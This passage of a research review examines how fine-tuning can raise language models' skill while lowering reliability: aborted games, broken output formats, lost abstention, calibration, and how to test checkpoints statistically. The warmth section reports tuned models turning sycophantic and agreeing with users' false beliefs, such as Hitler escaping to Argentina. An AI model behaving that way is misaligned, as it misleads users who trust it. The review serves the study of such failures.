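So the overall drop does not show that tuning made the model generally less able to finish unfamiliar games. The Chronicle result is much stronger evidence of a loss in that game, because a rate of 3.33% requires at least 30 episodes and the starting model had finished all of them. By the definitions used here, Li's tuning produced unevenness across game families and a loss in some of them.

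### The other entrants

Li's paper also lists the official scores of all eleven submissions. Seven scored lower on the unseen families than their starting models, although four of those seven had improved on the hidden tests of familiar games. In the clearest example, a team called LLP started from Qwen3.5-9B and raised its score on familiar games from 41.12 to 59.23, but its score on the unseen families fell from 24.91 to 22.09. The largest drop on the unseen families, from 43.51 to 30.02, was in a tuned 27-billion-parameter model that had also become worse at familiar games.

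Three of the seven came from the same team, and two of those three had identical scores on the unseen games, so the seven are not independent experiments. The published comparison gives only their total scores, so the drops could come from aborted games, worse play or both.

The starting model's score may explain part of the difference, because a low score has little room to fall. All four submissions that improved on the unseen families started from Qwen3.5-2B, which scored only 3.72 on them. All seven that declined started from models with four billion parameters or more, which scored between 18 and 44.

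One of Li's side experiments fits this explanation. Training the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B on 700 successful episodes from other models reduced its clemscore on the development set from 40.75 to 24.36. Training it instead on 303 of its own successful games reduced the score to 35.06. The same kind of imitation had more than tripled the smaller model's score. Li does not say how much of the larger model's drop came from aborted games.

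Across the eleven submissions, scores on the public games correlated strongly with scores on the hidden tests of familiar games ($r = 0.93$) but only weakly with scores on the unseen families of games ($r = 0.30$). These correlations are rough because there were few submissions and several were related. They still suggest that a team choosing its final model by the public score had little warning if the model had become worse at unfamiliar games.

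### Preference tuning that broke the game format

The most severe failure in Li's paper came from a method that Li abandoned before the final submission. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had a clemscore of 43.85 on the development set. Li then trained it with DPO on 3,973 pairs of dialogues. Each pair matched a successful game with a failed or aborted one that had the same opening message, and everything after that message counted as the answer.

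The clemscore fell to 12.35, slightly below the model's 13.05 before any tuning. The model had started writing introductory sentences before its game actions, which broke the strict format of Wordle, Codenames and other games. In Codenames, where players give clues that link words, even a sensible clue is useless to the game master if it follows a sentence the format doesn't allow.

Li then repeated the training with successful dialogues from only six stronger models, which left 1,337 pairs. The score recovered to 25.76, but Wordle and Codenames still ended in aborted games. In a third game, GuessWhat, the model played all six episodes and won none.

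Part of the explanation may be how DPO compares two answers. Its loss depends on the total probability of each text, so training can widen the gap between two long dialogues by changing the probability of any token in them, and most of those tokens are unrelated to why one game succeeded. If the successful dialogues contain more conversational text, training can make that style more probable, even in games that forbid it. The partial recovery with dialogues from selected models suggests that the source of the examples mattered, although that run also used far fewer pairs.

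The dialogue version of DPO in *Playpen* also compared whole games, and it too reduced the share of training games played, by 7 percentage points for the 8B model and 29 points for the 70B model compared with SFT alone. Horst and colleagues explain DPO's weak results by pointing to the effect mentioned earlier, in which the preferred answer itself loses probability. Li's experiment fits the definition of a loss because the model became much worse than the supervised model it started from. It does not show skill rising while reliability falls, because the total score collapsed and Li does not report the share of games played separately from the quality of play for this run.

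### Learning to play before learning to play well

Huq and Madhyastha designed their training around the two halves of the clemscore. They define playability as knowing the rules of interaction well enough to complete an episode without an abort, and treat making good decisions as a separate skill. They trained their model, which also started from Qwen3.5-2B, in three stages.

In the first stage, the small model imitated complete successful games. The second stage split the games into about 106,000 single decisions, each consisting of the history so far and the next reply. In the final version, a stronger model scored some of these examples and wrote faulty versions of correct replies for the small model to repair. The target reply always came from the original successful game, never from the stronger model. Only 100 of the 31,100 training examples were repairs.

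| | Played | Quality | Clemscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.57 | 41.70 | 11.91 |
| After whole games | 85.60 | 53.46 | 45.76 |
| After single decisions | 83.77 | 63.65 | 53.32 |
| Final model | 83.30 | 68.57 | 57.12 |

Almost all the improvement in finishing games came from the first stage. After that, quality rose by another 15 points while the played rate fell by 2.3 points. Huq and Madhyastha reasonably describe playability as nearly constant over the later stages. Their test of the untuned model gave a played rate of 28.57%, while Li's test of the same model on the public development games gave 30.95%, a difference about as large as the whole decline. Some of the 14 games have only three episodes, and one extra aborted episode in such a game lowers the average by 2.4 points.

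The final model finished almost three times as many games as the model before tuning, so it had not lost reliability overall. But about one game in six still ended in an abort, and the two later stages did not reduce that share. Skill seems to have kept improving after reliability levelled off.

The reasons for the later gains are less certain. The second stage gave slightly more weight to short, clean replies. The clemscore was 53.32 with this weighting and 46.18 without it, each from a single training run. That difference is surprisingly large, given that most of the weights were either 0.85 or 1.00. In the official evaluation, the model improved by 32.85 points on the hidden tests of familiar games but by only 6.53 on the unseen families.

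### Quiz questions that a program cannot read

Tuning can also make a model's output unusable in tasks other than games. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to produce random numbers from a distribution named in the prompt, typically one number with no other text. Their soft-target method gave the model the correct probability of every possible next token, while their hard-target method trained it on numbers drawn from the distribution.

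In one test, each model had to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions, with the correct answer equally likely to be A, B, C or D. A program first checked each output for a question, four options and a marked answer. Soft-target tuning lowered the share of outputs that passed this check for seven of the 12 models. The drop was sharp for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and for the smallest models. After tuning, none of the outputs from Qwen3-0.6B or Llama-3.2-1B passed.

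For most models, the questions that remained readable came closer to the requested balance. Baldelli and colleagues measured imbalance as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and requested shares. It is zero when the four letters are equally common. For GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 0.166 to 0.061, so the score again improved, but among fewer usable outputs.

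The same soft-target tuning helped Qwen3-0.6B give valid replies in the task it trained, which was generating random numbers. When asked to draw from familiar types of distribution with new parameters, the model gave a valid number 3.1% of the time before tuning and 96.1% after. It learned one strict format and lost the ability to produce another, which is an extreme case of uneven performance.

One possible cause is that the tuning spread probability over more opening tokens. In a separate test with requests such as naming a random city, it took 28 first tokens to cover 90% of GPT-OSS-20B's probability before soft-target tuning and 289 afterwards. This variety is useful for choosing a city but harmful when the next token has to be the label of option C. However, soft-target tuning preserved or improved the prediction of ordinary text in 11 of the 12 models, so they did not become more random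 everywhere. The training answers were also extremely short, so the models may have learned to stop before completing a question. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that the shift towards short answers may explain losses in arithmetic, but they do not test whether it explains the unreadable questions.

### Game length as a separate measure

A completion rate leaves out how many moves a game lasted. A model that breaks the rules on move 4 and one that breaks them on move 60 both fail to finish, but they may need different kinds of training. *LLM CHESS* recorded game length for released models that played Black against an opponent choosing random legal moves. Its results show how to interpret game length, but they don't show how fine-tuning changes it because the paper did not test any model before and after tuning.

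A model could ask to see the board and the legal moves before choosing. It lost if it failed three times in a row to give a valid action, or if it used ten conversation turns without moving. The game was a draw after 100 moves by each side. The game lengths below count both sides' moves, so the maximum is 200. Each model played 30 games.

| | Lost by breaking instructions | Drawn | Won by checkmate | Average length |
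|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0% | 96.7% | 0% | 197.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0% | 16.7% | 23.3% | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 90.0% | 6.7% | 0% | 64.1 |

Game length alone is a poor measure of reliability. o3 had the shortest games in the table and won all of them, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's games were short because it usually broke the instructions. Across all the models compared, those trained to reason at length averaged 93.7 moves per game and lost 24.4% of games by breaking instructions. The others averaged 73.9 moves and lost 71.9% that way.

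A model can also fail by playing until the game is cut off. Qwen2.5-Max never lost by breaking the instructions, but its games averaged 197.4 moves, so nearly all of them ran up to or close to the limit. It could keep making legal moves but could not checkmate an opponent who moved at random. If a cut-off game counts as unfinished, its completion rate is close to zero, but it would look as reliable as o3 if only broken instructions were counted. A tuning experiment that reports game length therefore also needs to report why each game ended, because shorter games after tuning could mean either faster wins or earlier rule breaches.

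## Losses of reliability outside games: facts, abstention and calibration

A program can reject an illegal chess move or an unreadable quiz question, but a wrong date in a fluent sentence goes unnoticed unless someone checks it. Outside games, reliability depends on whether a model's facts are right, whether it abstains when it lacks the answer, and whether its confidence matches its accuracy (calibration). Comparisons with the models before tuning show that tuning can damage factual accuracy and abstention. The evidence on calibration is mixed, and in one study tuning improved it greatly.

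### Tuning models to sound warm

The clearest loss appeared in an experiment on tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tuned five models to sound friendlier and then asked them factual questions. The models were GPT-4o, Mistral Small, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

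The training data came from 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues trained the five models to imitate the rewritten replies and tested each model after two passes through the data, when its warmth score had levelled off. That score measures how much more probable a text is after words like "My friend said" than after "The stranger said".

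The test used 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine), and 125 from Disinfo (conspiracy theories and other false claims). Before tuning, the models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. After tuning, the average error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. With adjustments for model and task, the overall rise was 7.4 points, and the number of errors grew by about 60% on average.

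The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 percentage points, which presumably describes particular models or kinds of message, since all four task averages are below 10 points. The Oxford Internet Institute's press summary, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), changes this to "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which turns percentage points into a relative increase and is well below the average relative increase.

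The harm was greater when users stated a false belief. A model that goes along with such a belief is called sycophantic. In one example from the Oxford summary, a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina and adds that he thinks so. The starting model answers that Hitler killed himself in Berlin, while the warm model replies that many people believe in the escape and that declassified documents support this.

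To measure this, Ibrahim and colleagues added sentences to the same questions. The table shows the warm models' error rate minus the starting models' error rate on the same messages, in percentage points.

| Message | Gap in error rate |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| With deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| With an emotion | 8.9 |
| With sadness | 11.9 |
| With a false belief | 11.0 |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

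The starting models already made more mistakes when users stated false beliefs, and the 11-point gap is in addition to that increase.

The warm models' scores on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics) hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU, so testing on these two common benchmarks alone would not have revealed most of the damage. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. The loss appeared mainly in free conversation, perhaps because multiple-choice questions leave little room to soften an answer, but the study did not identify which features of a task trigger it.

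### The same conversations in a cold style

Something other than warmth might have raised the error rates. Any training on a few thousand replies might overwrite some of a model's knowledge, and GPT-4o might have introduced mistakes while rewriting the replies. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore tuned three of the models (GPT-4o, Qwen and the larger Llama) on the same conversations with cold replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral.

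The cold models did about as well as their starting models or better, with error rates from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

The cold models are a useful control because they differed from the warm ones in little except the style of the replies they were trained on. If fine-tuning itself had caused the errors, the cold models should have lost accuracy too. Rewriting mistakes are also an unlikely explanation. According to Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so most mistakes from the first rewriting would have ended up in both sets of replies.

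Reply length explains little of the warm models' higher error rate. Their replies were shorter (734 characters on average, compared with 877), and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing untuned models to be warm also tended to raise error rates, though by a smaller amount and less consistently. When users stated false beliefs, the rise reached 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama. An instruction leaves the weights unchanged, so lost knowledge cannot explain these increases.

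The control is imperfect. The cold version of GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate, so each training step changed it less. Ibrahim and colleagues also acknowledge that the cold replies differed from the warm ones in more than warmth. The rewriting instructions for the warm set called for reassuring the user and validating their feelings, and validating a feeling is close to agreeing with a belief. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against this way of training for warmth, but a developer might be able to train a model on friendly replies that also contradict the user.

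The version published in *Nature* in April 2026 is more cautious than the preprint. The title's claim about warmth changed from "makes them less reliable" to "can reduce accuracy". The published version also extended the cold control from two models to three, which lowered the share of significant differences from about 90% to 79%. The main estimate of 7.4 points did not change.

On three of the four question sets, the error rates leave out replies in which a model refused or said it didn't know. Like conditional quality in games, these rates cover only the attempts that produced an answer, so they cannot show whether warmth also made the models answer questions they would previously have declined.

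### When "I don't know" becomes a wrong answer

In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) looked at questions that models declined to answer. They wanted models to be only as specific as their knowledge allows. For example, if a model gives several birthdays for Einstein, all in 1879, the best answer is "1879".

For questions about the dates and places of famous people's births and deaths, the training target was the most specific value shared by at least 16 of 20 answers sampled from each model. If the answers disagreed too much, the target was "I don't know". Other kinds of questions came from an existing dataset that lists correct answers at several levels of detail. For these, the target was the most detailed answer that the model could pick out from 20 wrong alternatives.

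The table shows results on question types absent from the training data. Besides measuring accuracy, Ellinger and Groh compared each pair of answers by a fixed rule. A correct answer beats an abstention, an abstention beats a wrong answer, and the more specific of two correct answers wins. In the remaining comparisons, the two answers tied or were both wrong.

| | Accuracy before → after | Tuned model preferred | Starting model preferred |
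|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 6.8% → 38.3% | 45.8% | 3.8% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 11.6% → 36.3% | 31.8% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.3% → 52.8% | 39.4% | 12.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25.4% → 36.2% | 14.1% | 46.6% |

Accuracy rose for all four models, but under the rule, Gemma's starting model won more than three times as many comparisons as its tuned version. In 916 of the 1,103 comparisons that the starting model won, tuning had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer. Tuning gave Gemma fewer than 300 additional correct answers, so it turned at least three abstentions into errors for every correct answer it added.

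Accuracy cannot reveal this because it gives abstentions and wrong answers the same score of zero. Take an invented model that answers 100 questions:

| | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| After tuning | 36 | 10 | 54 |

Accuracy rises from 25% to 36%, but the number of wrong answers more than doubles, and the share of given answers that are right falls from 50% to 40%. Suppose a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points and a right answer earns one. The total is $25 - 25\lambda$ before tuning and $36 - 54\lambda$ afterwards, so tuning helps only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.38. More generally, an answer with probability $p$ of being right is better than an abstention when

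$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Accuracy corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, where errors carry no penalty, so every guess is worthwhile. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

For dates and places, Ellinger and Groh used a score of this kind, which they call utility. A wrong answer scores −1, an abstention 0, and a correct answer between 0 and 1 depending on how much it narrows things down. For a correct date that covers a period of $w$ years, the score is

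$$G = \frac{\log(1000/w)}{\log(1000 \times 365)}$$

An exact day scores 1, a year about 0.54 and a century about 0.18.

Accuracy and utility sometimes moved in opposite directions. On questions about places, Gemma's accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points while its utility, multiplied by 100, fell by 2.7. Ministral's accuracy on the same questions fell by 12.2 points, from 44.1% to 31.9%, but its utility rose from −12.0 to 4.8. With that accuracy and utility, the tuned Ministral can have answered at most 27% of the questions wrongly, so it must have given no answer to at least 41%. Tuning probably replaced many of its wrong answers with abstentions, but it would look like a failure if judged by accuracy alone.

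Gemma's reliability may have fallen most because its starting model abstained most often, on at least 39% of the unfamiliar questions. LFM2.5's starting model gave the preferred answer in fewer than 4% of comparisons, so hardly any of its abstentions can have turned into errors.

Another possible explanation is the training data. The "I don't know" targets occurred only in questions about dates and places. For other questions, Ellinger and Groh dropped every example in which the model failed to recognise even the vaguest correct answer, so all the remaining examples showed it answering. Gemma may have learned from them to always answer such questions. Ellinger and Groh instead suggest that requiring 16 of 20 answers to agree, the same threshold for every model, may have encouraged answers despite some disagreement. They did not retrain with other thresholds, so neither explanation has been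 tested.

The preference rule is also so strict about errors that a nearly empty answer such as "an author" beats the answers of each model in the study more often than it loses to them, both before and after tuning. Users who can easily check answers might prefer the tuned Gemma. The results come from one main training run per model, and another language model, GPT-6 Luna, judged correctness.

### What calibration measures

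A user can cope with some wrong answers if the model's confidence shows which answers to doubt. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it is 80% confident in should be correct.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

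$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and the other two terms are their accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model makes 600 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and another 400 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its ECE is $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.12$.

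A low ECE does not make a model useful. If 61% of the comments on a website receive a like, a program that always predicts "like" with 61% confidence has an ECE of about zero, but its confidence never distinguishes one comment from another.

### Likes on a Luxembourgish news site

The 61% comes from a real dataset of readers' reactions to comments on the news site RTL.lu. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict whether a reader would like or dislike a comment, given 3 to 72 of that reader's earlier reactions. The models answered with a single token, 1 or 0, and its probability served as their confidence. The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of Ministral 3 on 57,185 reactions and tested them on 13,759 reactions by other readers.

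| | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, starting model | 49.1% | 0.165 | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| 3B, tuned | 70.9% | 0.009 | 73.0% | 64.3% |
| 8B, starting model | 53.6% | 0.200 | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| 8B, tuned | 75.8% | 0.006 | 78.3% | 66.2% |

The larger starting model was more accurate than the smaller one but worse calibrated, so accuracy and calibration don't always improve together. The 8B model's average confidence was about 74%, roughly 20 percentage points above its accuracy. It was almost as confident in its wrong predictions as in its right ones.

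Tuning improved both accuracy and calibration. The models also got better at telling liked comments from disliked ones, rather than learning only the overall share of likes. For a randomly chosen pair of one liked and one disliked comment, the 8B model assigned the liked comment the higher probability of a like 59% of the time before tuning and 83% of the time after.

This success is partly explained by the training method, which rewarded calibration directly because the supervised loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies, as in the earlier example of White's third move. The test data also came from the same website. Schwager and colleagues did not test the models on a different kind of data, where calibration might have been much worse. They also tested only one model family, on a yes-or-no task.

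### Spread-out probabilities after Arabic tuning

Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, got a less favourable result when they tested models in languages other than the tuning language. They tuned seven models on 4,800 reading-comprehension questions in Arabic dialects, then tested them on 100 questions in each of six other languages. The table shows average changes for five of the models. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability, is in bits and can be at most 2 here because every question had four options.

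| | Accuracy (points) | Entropy | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +33.5 | −0.34 | +0.29 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +22.0 | −0.63 | +0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +2.3 | +0.13 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | +0.12 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | +1.3 | +0.42 | −0.01 |

The two GPT-OSS models scored low before tuning, which shifted probability towards the correct answers. Without tuning, they improved by similar amounts when they reasoned before answering, which suggests that their low scores came from difficulty answering directly in the required format rather than from poor comprehension of the passages. Qwen3-4B-Instruct already answered 73% of the questions correctly, and tuning made it less decisive and barely more accurate. Tuning corrected 25 of its 600 answers and made 17 others wrong, a net gain of eight.

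Haj Ahmed and colleagues describe this as tuning that spreads out the probabilities of an already calibrated model. But they measured entropy, not expected calibration error, and spreading out an overconfident model's probabilities can improve its calibration.

The figures for Amharic suggest that the model was overconfident before tuning. Tuning shrank the gap between its two most probable answers by 0.43 on average, so the average gap must have been at least 0.43 beforehand. With four options, a gap that large requires an average confidence of at least $(1 + 3 \times 0.43)/4$, or about 57%. The model's accuracy in Amharic was only 37%, so its ECE before tuning was at least 0.2. Spreading out the probabilities may therefore have improved its calibration in that language.

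The change could still matter to users who sample answers instead of taking the most probable one. Sampled answers would be right about as often as before, because the average probability of the correct answer hardly changed, but repeated samples would disagree with one another more often.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, models that started poor at the task became more accurate and assigned more suitable probabilities. The unhelpful changes occurred in models that already did well, on languages missing from the tuning data. It is unknown whether those changes made calibration worse.

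### Which tuning does harm

In the warmth experiment, the tuned models made more factual errors than their own starting models. Mathematics was unaffected, but sad or mistaken users received worse answers than others. Fine-tuning made Gemma worse for anyone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one, although its utility on questions about dates rose from −2.6 to 15.5.

The Arabic study found small, uneven changes in Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy across languages, but did not establish a loss of calibration. In the Luxembourgish study, calibration improved proportionally more than accuracy, as tuning removed 97% of the 8B model's calibration error but only about half of its wrong predictions.

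What the models learned from the training examples seems to matter more than the number of examples, which does not separate the harmful cases from the others. The warm and cold models trained on the same number of replies, and the Luxembourgish models trained on about 15 times as many examples without apparent harm. The warm models learned to reassure users, and did so even when users needed correcting. Much of Gemma's training data showed it answering and never abstaining. In the Luxembourgish study, by contrast, the training loss rewarded the same probabilities that the test later measured. Only the comparison of warm and cold models changed the style of the examples while keeping nearly everything else the same, so this explanation remains a hypothesis for the other cases.

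## Detecting the trade-off during training

A developer can catch a fall in reliability during training by testing checkpoints (saved copies of the model) against the starting model. The test has to measure legality and completion directly, because the metrics that training software normally reports can improve while both get worse.

### What the training loss misses

The supervised loss does not depend on how a model divides its probability among the moves the player did not choose. A checkpoint that gives the recorded move 40% has the same loss on that position whether none or 30% of its sampled moves would be illegal. A model's entropy can also keep falling after its loss has levelled off, as happened with ChessGPT-play.

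Developers often calculate the loss on held-out examples as well. This validation loss can reveal that a model is memorising its training set, but it is still measured on text that the model did not write. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a study of fine-tuning agents, validation loss was lowest after the first pass through the data in 10 of 11 runs, but the checkpoint with the highest task success always came from the third pass or later. Stopping at the lowest loss would have kept a worse agent. The paper therefore selects checkpoints by having each one attempt held-out questions. Each checkpoint attempted each question only once, so neighbouring checkpoints often differed by less than the margin of error.

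Loss can rise while the success rate improves because loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the probability of a target token falls from 10% to 1%, the loss on that token rises by 2.3, even if another token was more likely both times.

Validation loss can also look good while a model gets worse in ways that the validation examples don't cover. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which studies harmful behaviour that emerges during fine-tuning, found that validation loss tracked performance on the training task but did not reflect the change in behaviour. In its medical experiments, none of the 11 models could be stopped early enough to avoid the harmful behaviour and still keep at least 90% of the improvement in loss. The paper recommends that companies offering fine-tuning as a service give customers access to intermediate checkpoints. Without that access, customers can test only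 the finished model.

### A procedure for every checkpoint

This procedure uses chess, but most of it also works for other tasks that a program can check.

1. Fix the test before training starts. Choose the positions, prompts, sampling settings, scoring program and software version, and write down the lowest acceptable legal-move and completion rates. Keep the test positions out of the training data.
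2. Run the starting model through the whole test, then run it again unchanged. It serves as the control, and the difference between its two runs shows how much scores vary when nothing has changed.
3. At each checkpoint, record the legal-move rate, the average centipawn loss of the legal moves and the share of full games that reach a valid end. Record why each unfinished game stopped.
4. Allow one attempt per move and give no list of legal moves. If the finished product will have a list or retries, test that set-up separately.
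5. Split the results by game phase and by how familiar the positions are.
6. Repeat the runs, especially if the model will choose its moves by random sampling.
7. Compare each checkpoint with the starting model position by position, and count the fixes and regressions.
8. Stop training or reject the checkpoint if a rate falls below its preset floor.
9. Test the chosen checkpoint on new positions that played no part in the choice.

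To split results by familiarity, a tester can grade positions by how close they are to the training data, as *Trapped in the Past?* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) does. To split results by game phase, the tester should take positions from a fixed set of complete games, because each checkpoint's own games may stop before the endgame. The tester can then weight each phase's results by that phase's share of a full game.

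The prompt needs to stay fixed because changing it can have a larger effect than changing the model. In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026) found that compressing a model's weights changed its accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points, while switching between three prompt layouts on one benchmark changed accuracy by 2 to 10 points.

The final test on new positions corrects for luck. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true completion rate of 90%, and each plays 100 games. The best of the ten will typically complete about 94% of its games, and its advantage will disappear when it plays another 100. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids this bias by choosing each checkpoint before evaluating it on independent test items.

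Full games take much longer to run than single positions. A developer with limited computing time could test fixed positions at every checkpoint and play full games at every fifth one, or whenever the legal-move rate drops.

### How many games a test needs

A small test will often miss a serious fall in the completion rate. To compare two models that play separate sets of games, the number of games each model needs is approximately

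$$n = \frac{(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the completion rates before and after tuning. The two $z$ values, 1.96 and 0.84, come from the normal distribution. They give the test a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For a fall from 95% to 90%,

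$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.10)}{0.05^2} \approx 430$$

Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% in the share of games finished takes about 430 games per model. With 100 games each, the test would detect that fall only about 27% of the time, even though the share of unfinished games had doubled. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% would take about 8,200 games per model.

These counts refer to games, not moves. Once a model stops tracking a piece correctly, it may attempt several illegal moves in the same game, so 4,000 moves from 100 games contain much less information than 4,000 moves that each come from a different game.

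Giving both models the same test positions can reduce the number needed, because a position that both get right or both get wrong says nothing about which is better. Zhuang and colleagues adapt a standard formula for this. With $m$ shared items, and models that disagree on a fraction $\rho$ of them, the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect is at most

$$\delta^* = (z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{m}}$$

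If two models disagree on 10% of 100 positions, the smallest difference a tester can reliably detect is about 9 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 5 points at the same rate of disagreement would take about 310 positions. The number needed depends on how often the models agree, which the tester has to guess in advance and check afterwards. Zhuang and colleagues could not check their guess because they had not kept the result for each item, so a tester should save every answer.

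Pairing is less useful for full games. Two models may start from the same position against the same opponent, but their games diverge as soon as they choose different moves. After that, one model's success is a poor predictor of whether the other will finish.

### Testing fixes against regressions

The earlier example of 1,000 questions had 120 fixes and 50 regressions. McNemar's test, introduced in 1947, shows whether chance could explain such an imbalance. It ignores the 830 questions on which the two models were both right or both wrong. If tuning had not changed accuracy, each of the other 170 would be equally likely to be a fix or a regression, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

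$$\frac{(120-50)^2}{120+50} = 28.8$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value of 28.8 or higher less than one time in a million, so the improvement in accuracy is almost certainly real.

The test does not show whether the 50 regressions are acceptable, or whether tuning caused all of them. Running the starting model twice helps answer the second question. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 test items. Rerunning the model with the same command changed 1.3% of its scores from right to wrong or the reverse. Running it with different software or hardware changed up to 2.8%. These changes come from tiny rounding differences in the calculations. At those rates, 13 to 28 scores would change on 1,000 questions. About half of the changes would look like regressions, so rounding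 could account for roughly 7 to 14 of the 50. Random sampling would add more noise.

Many answers can change without accuracy falling. In the same study, one compressed version of the model changed 8.7% of the scores with no loss of accuracy. Another changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 percentage points because its regressions outnumbered its fixes.

When the only concern is harm, Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact one-sided test, which calculates how often at least as many regressions would occur if fixes and regressions were equally likely. Suppose the 1,000 questions are chess positions, including 100 endgames, and the endgames show 4 fixes and 16 regressions. A fair coin tossed 20 times lands heads at least 16 times only 0.6% of the time, so the model has probably become worse at endgames, even though its overall score rose a lot.

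They also suggest saving time by removing items whose results are unlikely to change. On one large benchmark, they dropped questions that the model got always right or always wrong in ten slightly randomised runs. This nearly halved the test and kept about 86% of the changes that one kind of compression caused. The shortcut is riskier for fine-tuning, which can change a model much more than compression does. It would drop an endgame position that the starting model always gets right, even though a developer would want to notice a new failure there.

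### False alarms when watching many subgroups

Three game phases and two levels of familiarity make six subgroups. If nothing has changed and each subgroup's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, each checkpoint has a 26% chance of at least one. Over ten checkpoints, or 60 tests, the chance rises to 95%. These figures assume that the tests are independent. Successive checkpoints resemble one another, so the true chance over ten checkpoints would be lower, but a developer who stopped at every alarm would still rarely finish training.

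The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With six tests, the threshold becomes 0.83%, and the endgame result of 0.6% still counts as a significant decline. With 60 tests, the threshold is 0.083% and the same result doesn't count. The correction limits false alarms, but it also makes real damage in small subgroups easy to miss.

Kübler and colleagues describe three ways to combine the subgroups into one test:

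- The pooled test adds up all the fixes and regressions. It works best when the damage is spread across subgroups.
- The max drop test takes the subgroup with the strongest evidence of decline and uses simulated coin tosses to calculate how often chance would produce an equally extreme result in at least one subgroup. It works best when only one subgroup has become worse.
- Fisher's method combines the subgroups' separate p-values (the probabilities of results at least as extreme if nothing had changed). Its sensitivity lies between that of the pooled and max drop tests.

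The max drop test works best for uneven fine-tuning, because gains in openings can cancel out losses in endgames when the results are pooled. However, it covers only one checkpoint at a time.

A practical way to handle repeated testing is to retest a subgroup on new positions after an alarm, and stop training only if the decline reappears. If the subgroup's performance has not changed, two independent tests at the 5% level will both raise an alarm only 0.25% of the time. Retesting takes extra computing time only after an alarm, and the second test can use enough positions to estimate the size of the decline.

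### Four checkpoints of a chess model

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) followed several of these steps while training Qwen3-14B to play chess. The model first imitated 12,002 examples, each with a board string, a good move and a written explanation. Training then split into two branches, both of which used GRPO. In one, the model kept its written reasoning. In the other, before GRPO, it learned to replace part of the writing with silent reasoning, in which it feeds its internal values back into itself instead of turning them into words.

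Kshirsagar tested all four checkpoints on the same 100 positions, with one answer each and no list of legal moves:

| | Legal moves | Best move found | False checkmate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 38% | 9% | 28 |
| Written reasoning, after GRPO | 52% | 10% | 0 |
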